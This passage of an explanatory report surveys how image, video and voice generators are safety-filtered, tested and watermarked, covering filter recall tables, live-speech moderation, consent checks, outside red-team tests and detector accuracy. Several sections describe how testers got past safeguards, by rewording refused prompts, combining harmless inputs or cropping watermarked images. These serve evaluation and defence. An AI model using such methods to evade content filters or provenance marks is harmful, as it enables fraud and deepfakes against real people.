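| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99% |
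| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 97% |
| Violence or gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 96% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 100% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 95% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 96% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 94% |
| Nonviolent and violent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 94% |

No row covers forgery or fraud. They probably belong under "nonviolent and violent wrongdoing", which had the highest share of violating images shown and the lowest recall. The percentages are consistent with only 25 blocked images and 7 shown out of 245 prompts, so the recall is a rough estimate. The same calculation gives a recall of 74% for Flare and 80% for Images 2.0, but this is limited confirmation because all three models faced the same prompts. The category mixes violent and nonviolent acts, so the result for fraud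 alone could be much better or worse.

Fabricated or compromising pictures of real people fall under "Other", along with religious satire and attempts to get around the safeguards. Readers could not tell from that row if a filter did well on satire but badly on fake photographs of private individuals.

Filters handle sexual images better than fraud, perhaps because a forged receipt can look exactly like a sample for a training course. The policy also determines what counts as a violation. If OpenAI's rules allow realistic receipts, the grader marks every one as safe, including those later used in false expense claims. This may help explain why GPT Image 2, the model behind Images 2.0, refused so few requests in the test by Zhu and colleagues.

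Some of the other rows are easy to misread because their samples are small. For extremism, the share of violating images shown fell from 2.56% for Images 2.0 to zero for Sunburst, but that could be a difference of one image in a set of 39.

### Dangerous text inside a picture

An image generator that can write accurate text can include information in its pictures that a chatbot would refuse to give. OpenAI tested Images 2.0 by requesting pictures, such as infographics, that might help a novice make dangerous biological substances. A bioweapons expert reviewed the results and found a limited number accurate enough to be potentially useful.

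OpenAI responded by applying the safeguards it uses for models with high biological capability, including a policy written for images. It tested the safety model on 772 images and reported that recall and precision (the share of flagged images that violate the policy) were comparable to those of its text filters, but it did not give the figures. The two Images 2.5 models later scored below OpenAI's threshold for high capability in biology, but OpenAI kept the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

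### Why video and speech need different checks

Image and video filters can both check finished output, but a video filter has much more to examine. At 24 frames a second, a 15-second clip has 360 frames as well as a soundtrack. If a filter judged each frame separately and wrongly flagged one harmless frame in 1,000, and its errors were independent, it would flag at least one frame in about 30% of harmless clips (1 − 0.999³⁶⁰). The real figure would be lower because neighbouring frames look alike, but errors would still build up over the clip.

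Checking frames separately would also miss harm that comes from combining picture and sound. For example, every frame of a video might show an ordinary image of a politician at a lectern, while the soundtrack adds a false confession.

Live speech is harder to filter because there is no finished item to check. The original ChatGPT Voice wrote a reply as text and then converted it to speech, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026), so a filter could read the reply before the user heard it. Later systems produced speech directly but still took turns, and each turn was a separate block of audio (OpenAI, *Continuous voice interaction with GPT-Live*). GPT-Live, which OpenAI launched in July 2026, listens and speaks at the same time, deciding many times a second whether to talk, wait or interrupt.

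OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes a system that checks both sides of a conversation as it unfolds. If it detects a problem, it can steer the answer in a safer direction, interrupt it, play a spoken safety message or end the call. A filter that waited for the end of an answer would act too late, and holding back the audio for long would disrupt the conversation. But a filter that works during the conversation can't take back what the listener has already heard. At a typical speaking rate of 150 words a minute, one that takes two seconds to react lets through about five words. That hardly matters for a long set of instructions, but it may be enough for a threat.

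Speech also carries information that a transcript omits. "I need your help" is harmless as text, but it could begin a fraud if the listener hears it in an imitation of their daughter's voice. Developers therefore need to control whose voice a product produces as well as what it says.

### The feature Google held back

In video, Google mainly addressed that problem by withholding speech editing from Omni. In the May 2026 model card, Google DeepMind describes the restriction as temporary while it studies how to release the feature responsibly. A withheld feature is easier to assess than a filter because no classifier has to tell good requests from bad ones. But honest users lose the feature too, including someone who only wants to correct a word in their own recording.

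The restriction appears to remain in place. In October, Google's developer guide for version 1.1 still listed voice editing as unsupported. Developers could not add dialogue to an uploaded video of someone talking, although they could when extending a video that Omni had made. Oberoi reported more natural speech in version 1.2, but that is different from permission to change a real person's words. Google DeepMind announced no such change on its product page in late November.

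The restriction covers only speech. A fake video can still damage someone by showing them somewhere they never were or doing something they never did. Google relies on filters to address this, checking both prompts and generated videos. The filters vary by region. In the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, Google also blocks users from uploading or editing images of children.

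The model card describes the safety work only in general terms. Google filtered the training videos for safety, used "advanced production filters" and had specialist teams try to make the model fail. The card does not report how often those teams succeeded or what share of harmful videos the filters caught. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists an update to this card in August and a separate card for version 1.2 in November.

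### How Google checks consent for avatars

Avatars in Google's product speak new words in the user's own voice. This is the product's closest feature to voice cloning, so consent matters most for avatars.

According to Google's *Create, use & manage your avatar*, the account owner has to record their own face and voice and follow instructions such as turning their head. No other faces or voices may appear in the recording, and minors may not take part. Google may use the data, sometimes with the help of human reviewers, to verify that a real person is giving permission. Only the owner can then make videos with the avatar, and YouTube labels all of these videos as AI, according to Google's *Create, use & manage your avatar on YouTube*.

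The process is designed to confirm that a live person took part, but Google says it does not use the recordings to identify anyone. It therefore shows that someone consented to the use of their own face, but not who they are. That is reasonable here because the avatar will look like the person on camera, whatever name is on the account. Google has not published how often the check accepts an impostor or rejects a genuine user, so its reliability is unknown. The movement-based checks that Firc and colleagues tested made both kinds of mistake.

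A larger limitation is that users can put a person in a video without an avatar. Google says avatars are optional and people can still upload photographs instead. A photograph contains no voice recording, so the consent check still protects people's voices. But it does little to protect the face of a private individual whose picture someone else uploads. That protection depends on the filters and the user's honesty.

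Consent can also change over time. Users can delete their recordings, and Google deletes them automatically after three years without use, but videos already published stay online until someone removes them separately. In July, Android Authority's *Gemini could make avatars even better* (2026) reported text in the Gemini app suggesting that users might be able to share avatars with each other. If Google adds this, people who create an avatar will no longer control every video made with it, and Google may need to ask their permission each time.

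### What OpenAI reports about voice

OpenAI limits GPT-Live to predefined voices, nine of them in ChatGPT, and adds safeguards against imitating real people. This prevents the most direct form of impersonation, but a fraudster posing as a bank employee doesn't need a particular person's voice, so stopping such a call depends on judging the words. The risk is more than theoretical now that developers can connect the model to telephone calls, an option described in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live-1 in the API*.

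OpenAI reports a large safety improvement from Advanced Voice Mode to its successor, GPT-Live-1. The company transcribed recordings that users had agreed to share and evaluated the new model's replies for safety. GPT-Live-1 scored 0.97 on illicit behaviour, the category closest to fraud, compared with 0.74 for Advanced Voice Mode. On artificial prompts written to cover difficult cases, the scores were 0.97 and 0.63.

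The comparison probably overstates the new model's improvement. OpenAI built the first test around cases in which the existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. If two models are equally safe but make different mistakes, the second will look better on prompts chosen because the first failed. The gap in illicit behaviour is large enough that some of it is probably real, but how much is uncertain.

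These scores measure the model's answers, so they don't show how well the live filter works. OpenAI's internal and external testers also tried impersonation, scams and manipulation with the filters switched off. Early results suggested that the model already complied with policy on voice cloning and impersonation, but the card does not give the number of attempts or failures.

One of the card's assurances may also be weaker for developers' products than for ChatGPT. GPT-Live passes difficult tasks to another model, and the card says the work reflects that model's safety training. At launch, ChatGPT used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for these tasks. Developers can instead choose a model from another company, whose training OpenAI does not control. The card predates that option, and OpenAI has since published another card for GPT-Live-1.1.

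### The missing numbers

| Safety report | Violating outputs | Share the filters caught | Harmless outputs blocked | Forgery or fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Images 2.0 | Reported | Reported | Missing | Missing |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5 | Reported | Can be estimated | Missing | Missing |
| GPT-Live | Safety scores by subject | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Gemini Omni Flash, May 2026 | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |

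Even OpenAI's recall figures are hard to judge, because OpenAI doesn't report false positives, the harmless outputs that a filter wrongly blocks. A filter that blocked everything would have a recall of 100%. According to OpenAI, people create 4 billion images a week with its products. If a filter wrongly blocked one harmless image in 1,000, it would block about 4 million a week. OpenAI could probably catch more harmful images by making its filters stricter, but without that figure outsiders cannot tell how many more of ordinary users' harmless images would be blocked.

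OpenAI also doesn't report how many violating images reach people in normal use. It stresses that its adversarial prompts do not represent ordinary requests, so multiplying the 0.9% escape rate by 4 billion images a week would not give that number. If one image in 10,000 violated policy and the filters caught 96.1% of those, about 16,000 would get through each week. At one in a million, about 160 would. OpenAI says it monitors images in production, so it may be able to estimate the real rate.

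The most useful figures missing from developers' reports are how quickly the filter interrupts live speech after the first harmful words and how often testers got the model to imitate a real person's voice.

Developers can report more than this. In November, OpenAI (2026) published a separate card for its classifier that detects child sexual abuse images, with sections on performance in live use, precision and differences between demographic groups. A similar report on forged documents would be harder to produce, because people disagree about which realistic documents a generator should refuse to make.

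## What do outside tests and unfiltered tools show?

In OpenAI's own tests, about 1% of the images from adversarial prompts broke its rules and were not blocked, but outside testers have reported failure rates of up to 80% for its products. Much of the gap probably exists because OpenAI counts images that violate its policies, while outside testers usually count realistic pictures of events that never happened, which may violate no policy. Filters also cover only part of the market, because some voice-cloning services require almost no proof of consent and anyone can run an open image model without a filter. Filters at large companies still seem to prevent casual misuse, but probably do much less against people willing to look for another tool.

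### Voice cloning

Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* reviewed products from six companies in March 2025 and found that four took no basic steps to stop unauthorised cloning. The testers used existing audio of an employee, according to IT Brew (2025). ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only asked them to tick a box confirming they had the right to clone the voice. Descript asked for a spoken consent statement and Resemble AI for a live recording, but the testers considered both easy to get around.

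Testing one voice per product is not enough to measure how often a filter fails, but it is enough to show that a product has no real consent check. The companies may have added checks since the test. Consumer Reports argued that products with minimal safeguards might already break consumer protection law, and called for a technical way to confirm that the speaker consents.

OpenAI and Google, the two leading developers of any-to-any products, are stricter. OpenAI limits its voice model to preset voices, and Google makes users record themselves before it creates an avatar. A fraudster trying to imitate someone's relative in 2025 would therefore have found a specialised service more useful than either company's product.

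### False news and real people

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false stories, tried 20 false news claims on three image generators in an early test. Grok made images supporting 16 of them, Midjourney 9 and OpenAI's DALL-E only 2.

Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025, *OpenAI's Sora*) ran a similar test for the company on 14 October 2025, using Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator. They chose 20 recent false claims, none about named officials, because Sora's rules barred videos of public figures. When Sora refused a request, they reworded it up to twice. Sora made videos for 16 of the claims, 11 of them on the first attempt. Most of the videos looked like news broadcasts, with an anchor reading the claim.

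The test covered only 20 claims, so the 95% interval around that 80% runs from about 58% to 92%. It also measures what Sora would make on request, not how often people asked for such videos. But it includes a rare comparison with an existing fake. Sora's video of a toddler supposedly detained by immigration officers looked more realistic than the blurry, cropped picture that had originally spread with the false claim.

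OpenAI's image products seem to have become more permissive since the DALL-E test. Columbia Journalism Review reported that OpenAI loosened its restrictions on images in 2025. The Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, asked six generators to show 15 public figures at a protest. Grok depicted all 15, ChatGPT's image generator depicted about half, and Sora was highly restricted.

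NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI's new image generator produced images supporting false claims about candidates in the US midterm elections 80% of the time. DALL-E's rate had been 10%, but on different claims, so the two figures do not measure how much changed. In December, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* (2026) found that ChatGPT readily made fake front pages of real newspapers with false claims about European leaders. NewsGuard sells safety services to AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in finding problems.

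The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, reached a more favourable conclusion about OpenAI. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, describes tests the center ran between February and August and repeated in October. In the first round, every generator produced convincing false content, such as a picture of someone stuffing a ballot drop box or a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. By October, ChatGPT consistently answered the election-fraud prompts with cartoons. The other products did worse or stayed about the same. Gemini no longer put a visible mark on its images, and Meta AI made a fake executive order that it had refused in April, although some of the text was garbled. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, concluded that only one of six companies had really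 improved.

The two October findings about ChatGPT can both be true because the Brennan Center's prompts concerned election fraud and official documents, while NewsGuard's concerned individual candidates. OpenAI may have strengthened its rules for fraud and documents but not for candidates, which would explain how ChatGPT could pass one election test and fail the other.

The Brennan Center also gave six chatbots false election claims as text, and all six declined to endorse them, even when pressed. Similarly, Lee and colleagues found that GPT-5 usually refuses harmful requests for text but not for images. However, endorsing a lie and producing one on request are different tasks. Ahmed mentions that Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to help place almost 100 fabricated news stories, so text safeguards can also fail when the user asks for an article rather than an opinion.

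Some of the failures look easy to fix. In the first round, one version of ChatGPT would make a fake Homeland Security memo only with a label marking it as fictional, but the product's fast mode removed the label when asked. OpenAI had fixed this by October. Partial refusals are a harder problem. Several generators made most of the requested scene but left out the detail that made it incriminating, and the testers found that a competitor's product would restore it. A partial refusal therefore protects people only if other companies have the same rule.

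### Sora and the use of real people's likenesses

On 30 September 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2 as a free iPhone app for making and sharing short videos. People downloaded it a million times in five days. OpenAI said it would block depictions of public figures who had not agreed to appear. Users could upload their own likeness for use in videos through a feature called "cameo".

These rules seem to have protected living public figures fairly well. Sora was among the strictest products in the Tow Center's test, and it blocked Rubinson and Chomnalez's requests for videos of Donald Trump and Elon Musk. They did get a lookalike of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, on 10 October, but could not repeat the result five days later.

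The rules worked less well for the dead, who cannot give or refuse consent. Users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. and the children's television host Mister Rogers doing outlandish things. OpenAI restricted such videos only after an outcry from family estates and an actors' union, according to NPR's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026).

Consent rules also did not prevent false scenes with invented people. Three Sora videos that appeared to show police detaining and pepper-spraying left-wing protesters received millions of views in October 2025. When Rubinson and Chomnalez later asked for a video of the National Guard pepper-spraying protesters, Sora blocked the request. OpenAI may have reacted to the viral videos, but the testers could not tell why Sora blocked some claims and allowed others. RMIT's *The Repost #07* (2025) reports that misinformation researchers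 considered the app's safeguards effectively "not real" because they could generate videos of mass shootings despite a ban on promoting violence.

On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, giving commercial reasons. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that the company wanted to narrow its focus and that Sora was using a lot of scarce computing power. New downloads had already dropped 32% between November and December 2025, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that Sora was losing roughly $1 million a day and that daily users had fallen to less than half of a peak of about a million.

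The day before it announced the closure, OpenAI published a post about strengthening Sora's safeguards, which suggests that it did not plan the closure as a safety measure. Sam Gregory, who runs Witness, a non-profit that works against deceptive AI, complained that companies seem to change course for business reasons, not because of harm (quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre).

According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the Sora app and website closed on 26 April, and the service for developers was due to end on 24 September. Less than a month after the app closed, Google introduced Omni with an avatar feature based on the same idea as Sora's cameos. 9to5Google's *Gemini Omni, the ‘create anything’ model, starts today with lifelike video* (2026) describes the feature as taking a cue from Sora.

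### Harm from a combination of inputs

Sora's users mostly typed a description, but newer video generators accept several kinds of input at once. Filters therefore have more to check, and a request can be harmful even if each part is harmless on its own. *Multi2AV-Safety* (Jiang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured how well generators and filters handle such requests.

In August 2026, the researchers published a paper with a benchmark of 11,024 harmful requests for video with sound. Each request combines at least two of text, images, audio and video, and the benchmark covers all 11 possible combinations. In 1,450 requests, every input is harmless on its own. In 7,224, some but not all inputs are harmful, and in 2,350, all are harmful.

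A filter that checked each input separately would miss the 1,450 requests in the first group, however accurate it was, so its recall could not exceed about 87% ((11,024 − 1,450) ÷ 11,024).

The researchers tested three open generators and one commercial service, and three experts reviewed all 32,592 videos. LTX-2 produced the intended harm for 91.7% of the requests it received, daVinci-MagiHuman for 78.8% and MiniMax-H3 for 73.2%. The commercial service, Seedance 2.0, did so for 34.0%. The researchers did not test two of the open models on every combination, so those models' rates are not strictly comparable with the others.

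Seedance's safeguards helped mainly by refusing requests. Judging from the totals, it refused about 4,300 of its 11,024 requests, or 39%, assuming the open models returned a video for every request. More than half of the videos it made were harmful. Its safeguards were also inconsistent across input types, with 65.9% of attempts succeeding when a request combined text, audio and video, compared with 5.5% for images, audio and video.

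Jiang and colleagues separately tested eight existing filters that check a request before generation. Six could not read every type of input and caught between 9.7% and 59.6% of the harmful requests. The table shows the recall of the other two, which could read all four types, and of PerceptGuard, a filter the researchers built.

| Inputs in the request | Requests | Qwen3-Omni | GuardReasoner-Omni | PerceptGuard |
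|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 8,849 | 63.1% | 73.9% | 84.3% |
| Three | 1,500 | 55.2% | 61.7% | 91.9% |
| Four | 675 | 52.6% | 61.2% | 95.9% |
| All requests | 11,024 | 61.4% | 71.5% | 86.1% |

Fewer than half of GuardReasoner-Omni's failures came from requests whose inputs were harmless separately but harmful together. It missed 28.5% of the requests, or about 3,140, and only 1,450 requests were of that kind. Therefore, at least about 1,690 of the missed requests contained an input that was harmful by itself.

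Adding harmless material seems to make these filters miss more harmful inputs. When the researchers added harmless inputs around the same harmful one, recall fell from 73% to 56% for GuardReasoner-Omni and from 79% to 60% for Qwen3-Omni. This is better evidence than the decline in the table, because the groups there also differ in their share of disguised requests, which are harder to recognise.

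PerceptGuard did better partly because the researchers trained it to compare the risk of a whole request with the risk of its parts. This training raised recall from 71.4% to 76.2%, and further training raised it to 86.1%. The same team designed the benchmark and trained the filter on similar kinds of risk, so PerceptGuard's advantage may be smaller on requests that other people write.

The study also reports false positives, which developers' safety reports leave out. Of 550 harmless requests, GuardReasoner-Omni wrongly flagged 132, Qwen3-Omni 56 and PerceptGuard 47. Even PerceptGuard would block about one harmless request in 12, which would be hard to accept in a popular product.

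AI graders had trouble with the finished videos too. The three AI models that the researchers first used as judges agreed unanimously on only 62% of the videos, while the human experts agreed on 96%. The models sometimes missed harm that came from sound and picture together. OpenAI's reported results for images also depend on an AI grader, although still pictures are easier to judge than videos.

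The study did not test Google's Omni, whose filters may work better. Checking the finished video could also catch harm that was spread across several inputs, because the video combines them. For images, OpenAI's output filter had higher recall than its request filter.

### Models without filters

Filters at OpenAI or Google have no effect on models people run on their own computers. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted publicly available image models that people had adapted to depict a particular person. On Civitai, a site for sharing such models, they found 34,439 tagged "Celebrity", which users had downloaded 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024.

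The researchers examined about 2,000 models of identifiable people more closely, and 96% depicted women. Not all the people depicted were famous, and one whose model was tagged "Celebrity" had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

These figures do not measure how many sexual images people made. Someone could download a model and never use it, or use it to make thousands of pictures. Creators labelled 14.5% of the models "sexy" and 0.2% "nude", but they had a reason to avoid explicit labels because Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people. The study also missed models that people exchanged privately.

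Many people seem to prefer tools that need no installation. In a newer count, Mantzarlis reported that the ten most popular nudification sites received more than 38 million visits in October 2026, more than twice the number of downloads of Civitai's celebrity models in about two years. Visits and downloads measure different things, and one download can replace many visits. But sites that need no installation clearly attract a large audience even though free open models are available.

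### Does misuse simply move elsewhere?

If people can always find another tool, a stricter filter might only change where they make harmful images. The effect depends on how many of them look for one. Suppose a filter stops 900 harmful requests, each from a different user. If 90% of those users get the same result elsewhere, the filter prevents 90 harmful images, but if only 20% do, it prevents 720.

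For organised fraud, *d* is probably close to 1. A scam worker with a quota has a reason to try several services, and the voice-cloning review suggests that in 2025 the next service often required users only to tick a box. *d* is probably also close to 1 for someone determined to harass a former partner.

As the Grok case suggests, many people who act on impulse probably join in when a tool is already in front of them but would not look for another one.

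The rules of the sites that host open models may also matter. Hugging Face, the other large site in the study by Hawkins and colleagues, prohibited content published without the consent of the people it depicted. Civitai's policy was less clear about models that used real people's likenesses without consent. Models of identifiable people made up 197 of the 5,158 models examined on Hugging Face (3.8%), compared with 1,884 of 10,191 on Civitai (18.5%). Hugging Face's rule may have discouraged some creators from making such models, or it may have sent them to Civitai. The difference may also reflect the sites' different users and slight differences in how the researchers selected models from each.

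The timing of uploads to Civitai suggests that better tools lead to more misuse and do not just replace older ones. When Black Forest Labs released Flux, an improved open model, in August 2024, the number of new celebrity models on the site jumped. By December, users were adding almost 2,400 a month. If demand had been fixed, creators would mostly have switched from older models to Flux, and the number of uploads would have changed little. Civitai was also growing, so Flux may not have caused the whole increase.

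Moving elsewhere is also harder when only a few people supply the tools. Of the 2,804 users who uploaded celebrity models to Civitai, 1,397 uploaded just one. The other half uploaded about 96% of the models, and a single user uploaded 975. Banning the most active accounts could therefore remove a large share of the models from the site, but not the copies people had already downloaded. Civitai enforced its ban on realistic models of children much more actively, and Hawkins and colleagues found none on the site.

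App stores can put pressure on companies that offer their products through phone apps. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study that maps the technologies behind AI-generated intimate images, cites an NBC News report that Apple threatened to remove Grok from its App Store over sexualised deepfakes. Apple has no such influence over someone running an open model at home, though doing so takes more effort than opening an app.

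## Can watermarks, metadata or detectors identify synthetic media?

Some harmful pictures and recordings get past developers' filters, and others come from tools that have none, so people also need ways to identify synthetic media already in circulation. They can check for signed metadata or a hidden watermark, or run software trained to recognise AI output. A company's mark is strong evidence that its AI made or edited the file, but a file without one could easily be synthetic too, because many generators don't add marks and ordinary editing can destroy them. Trained detectors don't need a mark, but they make too many mistakes to rely on alone.

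### Content Credentials

In 2021, six companies, including Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, began developing Content Credentials, a standard for recording a file's origin in its metadata, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) oversees the standard, and people often call the metadata C2PA too.

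When a generator finishes an image, its software writes a short record called a manifest, which can list the tool, the time and any edits. The software also calculates a hash of the image, a string of characters that changes if even one pixel changes. It puts the hash in the manifest and signs the manifest with a key that only the developer holds.

To verify the file, a checker calculates the hash again and compares it with the one in the manifest. If somebody has altered the picture, the two will differ. The checker then uses the developer's public key to confirm the signature, and looks up whether a recognised authority vouches for that key. Editing programs that support the standard add their own signed entries, so a file can carry a record of its edits.

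The signature reveals tampering, but it doesn't keep the manifest attached to the file. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that uploads, downloads, resizing, screenshots and format changes can remove or break the metadata. A screenshot, for example, is a new file that shows the same picture without the original's metadata.

TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* describes C2PA's partial remedy for lost metadata. The developer can store a copy of the manifest elsewhere and link the picture to it through a watermark or a fingerprint based on the picture's appearance. A checker can then find the manifest even after the file has lost its own copy.

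### Watermarks

A watermark is part of the picture or sound itself, so it can survive a screenshot. In one simple design, the generator makes many tiny, invisible changes to the pixels, following a secret pattern. A detector that has the pattern reads each of those places as a 0 or a 1, and reports a watermark if the number of readings that match the pattern reaches a threshold.

Some unmarked files will match by chance. If the pattern has 20 independent marks, each has a 50% chance of matching in an unmarked file, so the chance that all 20 match is (1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576, or about one in a million. Google's checks in Search, the Gemini app and Chrome handle more than a million requests a day, according to *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026). If none of those files had a watermark, requiring all 20 marks to match would produce about one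 false match a day.

Requiring every mark to match would miss many edited images. If an edit reverses each of 20 marks with a probability of 10%, only 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% of watermarked images would still match on all 20. A lower threshold would catch more of them but also produce more false matches. The table compares three rules.

| Marks that must match | Chance of a false match | Edited images the detector still recognises |
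|---|---|---|
| All 20 of 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 12% |
| At least 18 of 20 | About 1 in 5,000 | 68% |
| At least 80 of 100 | About 1 in 1.8 billion | 99.9% |

The longer pattern does better on both measures, but hiding 100 marks without visibly changing the picture is harder than hiding 20. Real marks are also not fully independent, since a crop can remove a whole group at once. A watermark's actual error rates therefore have to be measured in tests.

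Watermarks and metadata complement each other. A watermark can usually hold much less information than a metadata manifest, perhaps only an identifier, but it is more likely to last.

### Which edits a watermark survives

The clearest public test on images is of Content Seal, the watermark in Meta's image model Muse Image, which launched in July 2026. Reuters generated 40 images with the model and ran them through Meta's detector, GDN Online reported. The detector recognised all 40 originals but missed 22 of them (55%) after Reuters cropped them to between a third and a half of their original size.

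With only 40 images, the true failure rate for such crops could be from about 40% to 69%. These were large crops, and Meta responded that heavy cropping may remove the signal. But people often crop a picture before they share it, and Meta's website had said the tool could identify cropped images.

OpenAI says that watermarks can survive changes such as screenshots better than metadata, but its announcement gives no error rates. NewsGuard found that Google's Gemini chatbot recognised images from Google's Nano Banana Pro in all five tests, even after testers removed the visible watermark. Five successes are encouraging, but a detector that worked only 60% of the time would still pass all five tests about 8% of the time.

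Audio watermarks have to survive compression, background noise and sometimes a telephone line. Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI models?*, tested nine audio watermarks against 22 types of distortion, and none withstood all 22.

Video gives a detector more chances to read a watermark, because a mark that is unreadable in one frame may be readable in the next. But social media platforms usually compress video, which affects every frame. The European Broadcasting Union's EBU Spotlight (2026) warns that Google's detector can struggle with heavily compressed or edited files. People can also deliberately remove watermarks in some cases, according to an Engadget report that Constantin cites.

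### Who marks what

Google's watermark, SynthID, has the widest known coverage. The company has used it on more than 180 billion images and videos since 2023, and on 240,000 years' worth of audio. On 7 October 2026, Google opened SynthID Detector, a free website, to everyone. Previously, only journalists, researchers and other early testers could use it.

Google's SynthID detector became much more useful when OpenAI adopted the watermark, because people can now use one tool to check whether an image came from either company. OpenAI had attached Content Credentials to its images since 2024, and in April 2026 its safety card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 mentioned a watermark that OpenAI could check with internal tools. On 19 May, OpenAI announced that images from ChatGPT, Codex and its API would carry SynthID. It added audio on 31 July and text in the EU on 5 October.

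| Company | Metadata | Watermark | Public checker accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Content Credentials | SynthID | Images, video, audio |
| OpenAI | Content Credentials | SynthID | Images, audio, PDFs |
| Meta | An older format from the press industry | Content Seal | Images, video, audio |
| ByteDance (TikTok, CapCut) | Content Credentials | Its own | Images, video |

Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao also use SynthID, and Google's *Advancing AI safely and responsibly* says that Apple will soon join them. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) also names ElevenLabs as a partner. That would extend SynthID to a commercial voice-cloning service, but Constantin's October list of companies whose media the detector recognises does not include ElevenLabs.

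Open models are the largest gap, because a person who runs a model on their own computer controls whether it adds a mark. Black Forest Labs, the maker of Flux, has signed an EU code on marking, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026). But signing the code doesn't change the copies of Flux that people have already downloaded.

Commercial products have gaps too. The Washington Post found in October 2025 that Sora attached Content Credentials in its app but not in the version for developers. OpenAI's public checker can't examine video, so some journalists upload still frames from a clip. Pictures that OpenAI's products made before May 2026 have no SynthID watermark.

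Many companies have not given the public a way to check media for their marks. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, a test conducted with Witness in August 2026, covered 13 companies, including Google, Midjourney, ElevenLabs and the company behind Grok. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that correctly identified every test image from its own generator.

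### Do platforms keep and show the marks?

Most people will never upload a picture to a detector, so they depend on social media platforms to read the marks and display a label. In October 2025, The Washington Post made a Sora video, confirmed that it contained Content Credentials, and posted it on eight platforms. All eight removed the metadata. Only YouTube told viewers that the clip was "altered or synthetic", and viewers had to click to open the description to see the notice.

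That test used a single video, but Indicator, a publication about online deception, has carried out two larger audits. In the first, also in October 2025, it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled only 169 of them (33%). *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports the second audit, for which Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. By March 2026, every platform except Instagram had improved.

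IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026) explains the pattern in the platforms' failures. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, created the vocabulary that all three developers use to declare that AI made a picture. Google and OpenAI put this declaration inside Content Credentials, using different versions of the C2PA standard, while Meta put it in ordinary photo metadata. The table combines Indicator's percentages with the IPTC's account of whose content each platform recognised.

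| Platform | AI content labelled, March 2026 | Whose content it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Google and OpenAI, but not Meta |
| Pinterest | 67% | Meta and OpenAI, but not Google |
| YouTube | About 50% | OpenAI, but not Meta |
| TikTok | About 33% | Not Meta |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | Some from Meta |

LinkedIn and Pinterest each missed content from one developer, a different one in each case. A platform that combined their methods could therefore have labelled nearly everything in the test with existing technology. This supports the view of Brendan Quinn, the IPTC's managing director, who told Indicator that the platforms have the talent to adopt the standard and "simply need the will".

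In the audits, Indicator uploaded files that still had their original metadata. A fake often passes through several apps first, so these percentages are probably higher than the share of AI content that platforms label in practice. If platforms also checked for watermarks, they could recognise some files that have lost their metadata.

### Detectors trained on examples

A trained detector doesn't rely on the generator adding a watermark or metadata. Its developers collect genuine and synthetic files, label each one, and train a network to predict the label. The network learns whatever separates the two groups, such as unusual patterns in a picture's fine detail. It gives each new file a score, and whoever uses the detector decides how high a score counts as fake.

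In the summer of 2026, Nvidia introduced a detector of this kind for broadcasters, news agencies and content moderators. It scores every frame of a video and then the whole clip. Nvidia says the detector's signals withstand compression. EBU Spotlight got mixed results from the demo version.

The main weakness of detectors is that they are trained on older fakes. The CISPA detectors, for example, missed many images from unified models until the researchers retrained one of the detectors. Real-world files also vary more than laboratory collections. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues (2025) collected about 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that had circulated in 2024, and tested leading open-source detectors on them.

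The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random fake a more suspicious score than a random genuine file. AUC was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images on the new files than on earlier test collections. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so a detector that drops this far from a nearly perfect score does little better than guessing. Commercial detectors and detectors trained further on the new files did better, but neither group matched human forensic analysts.

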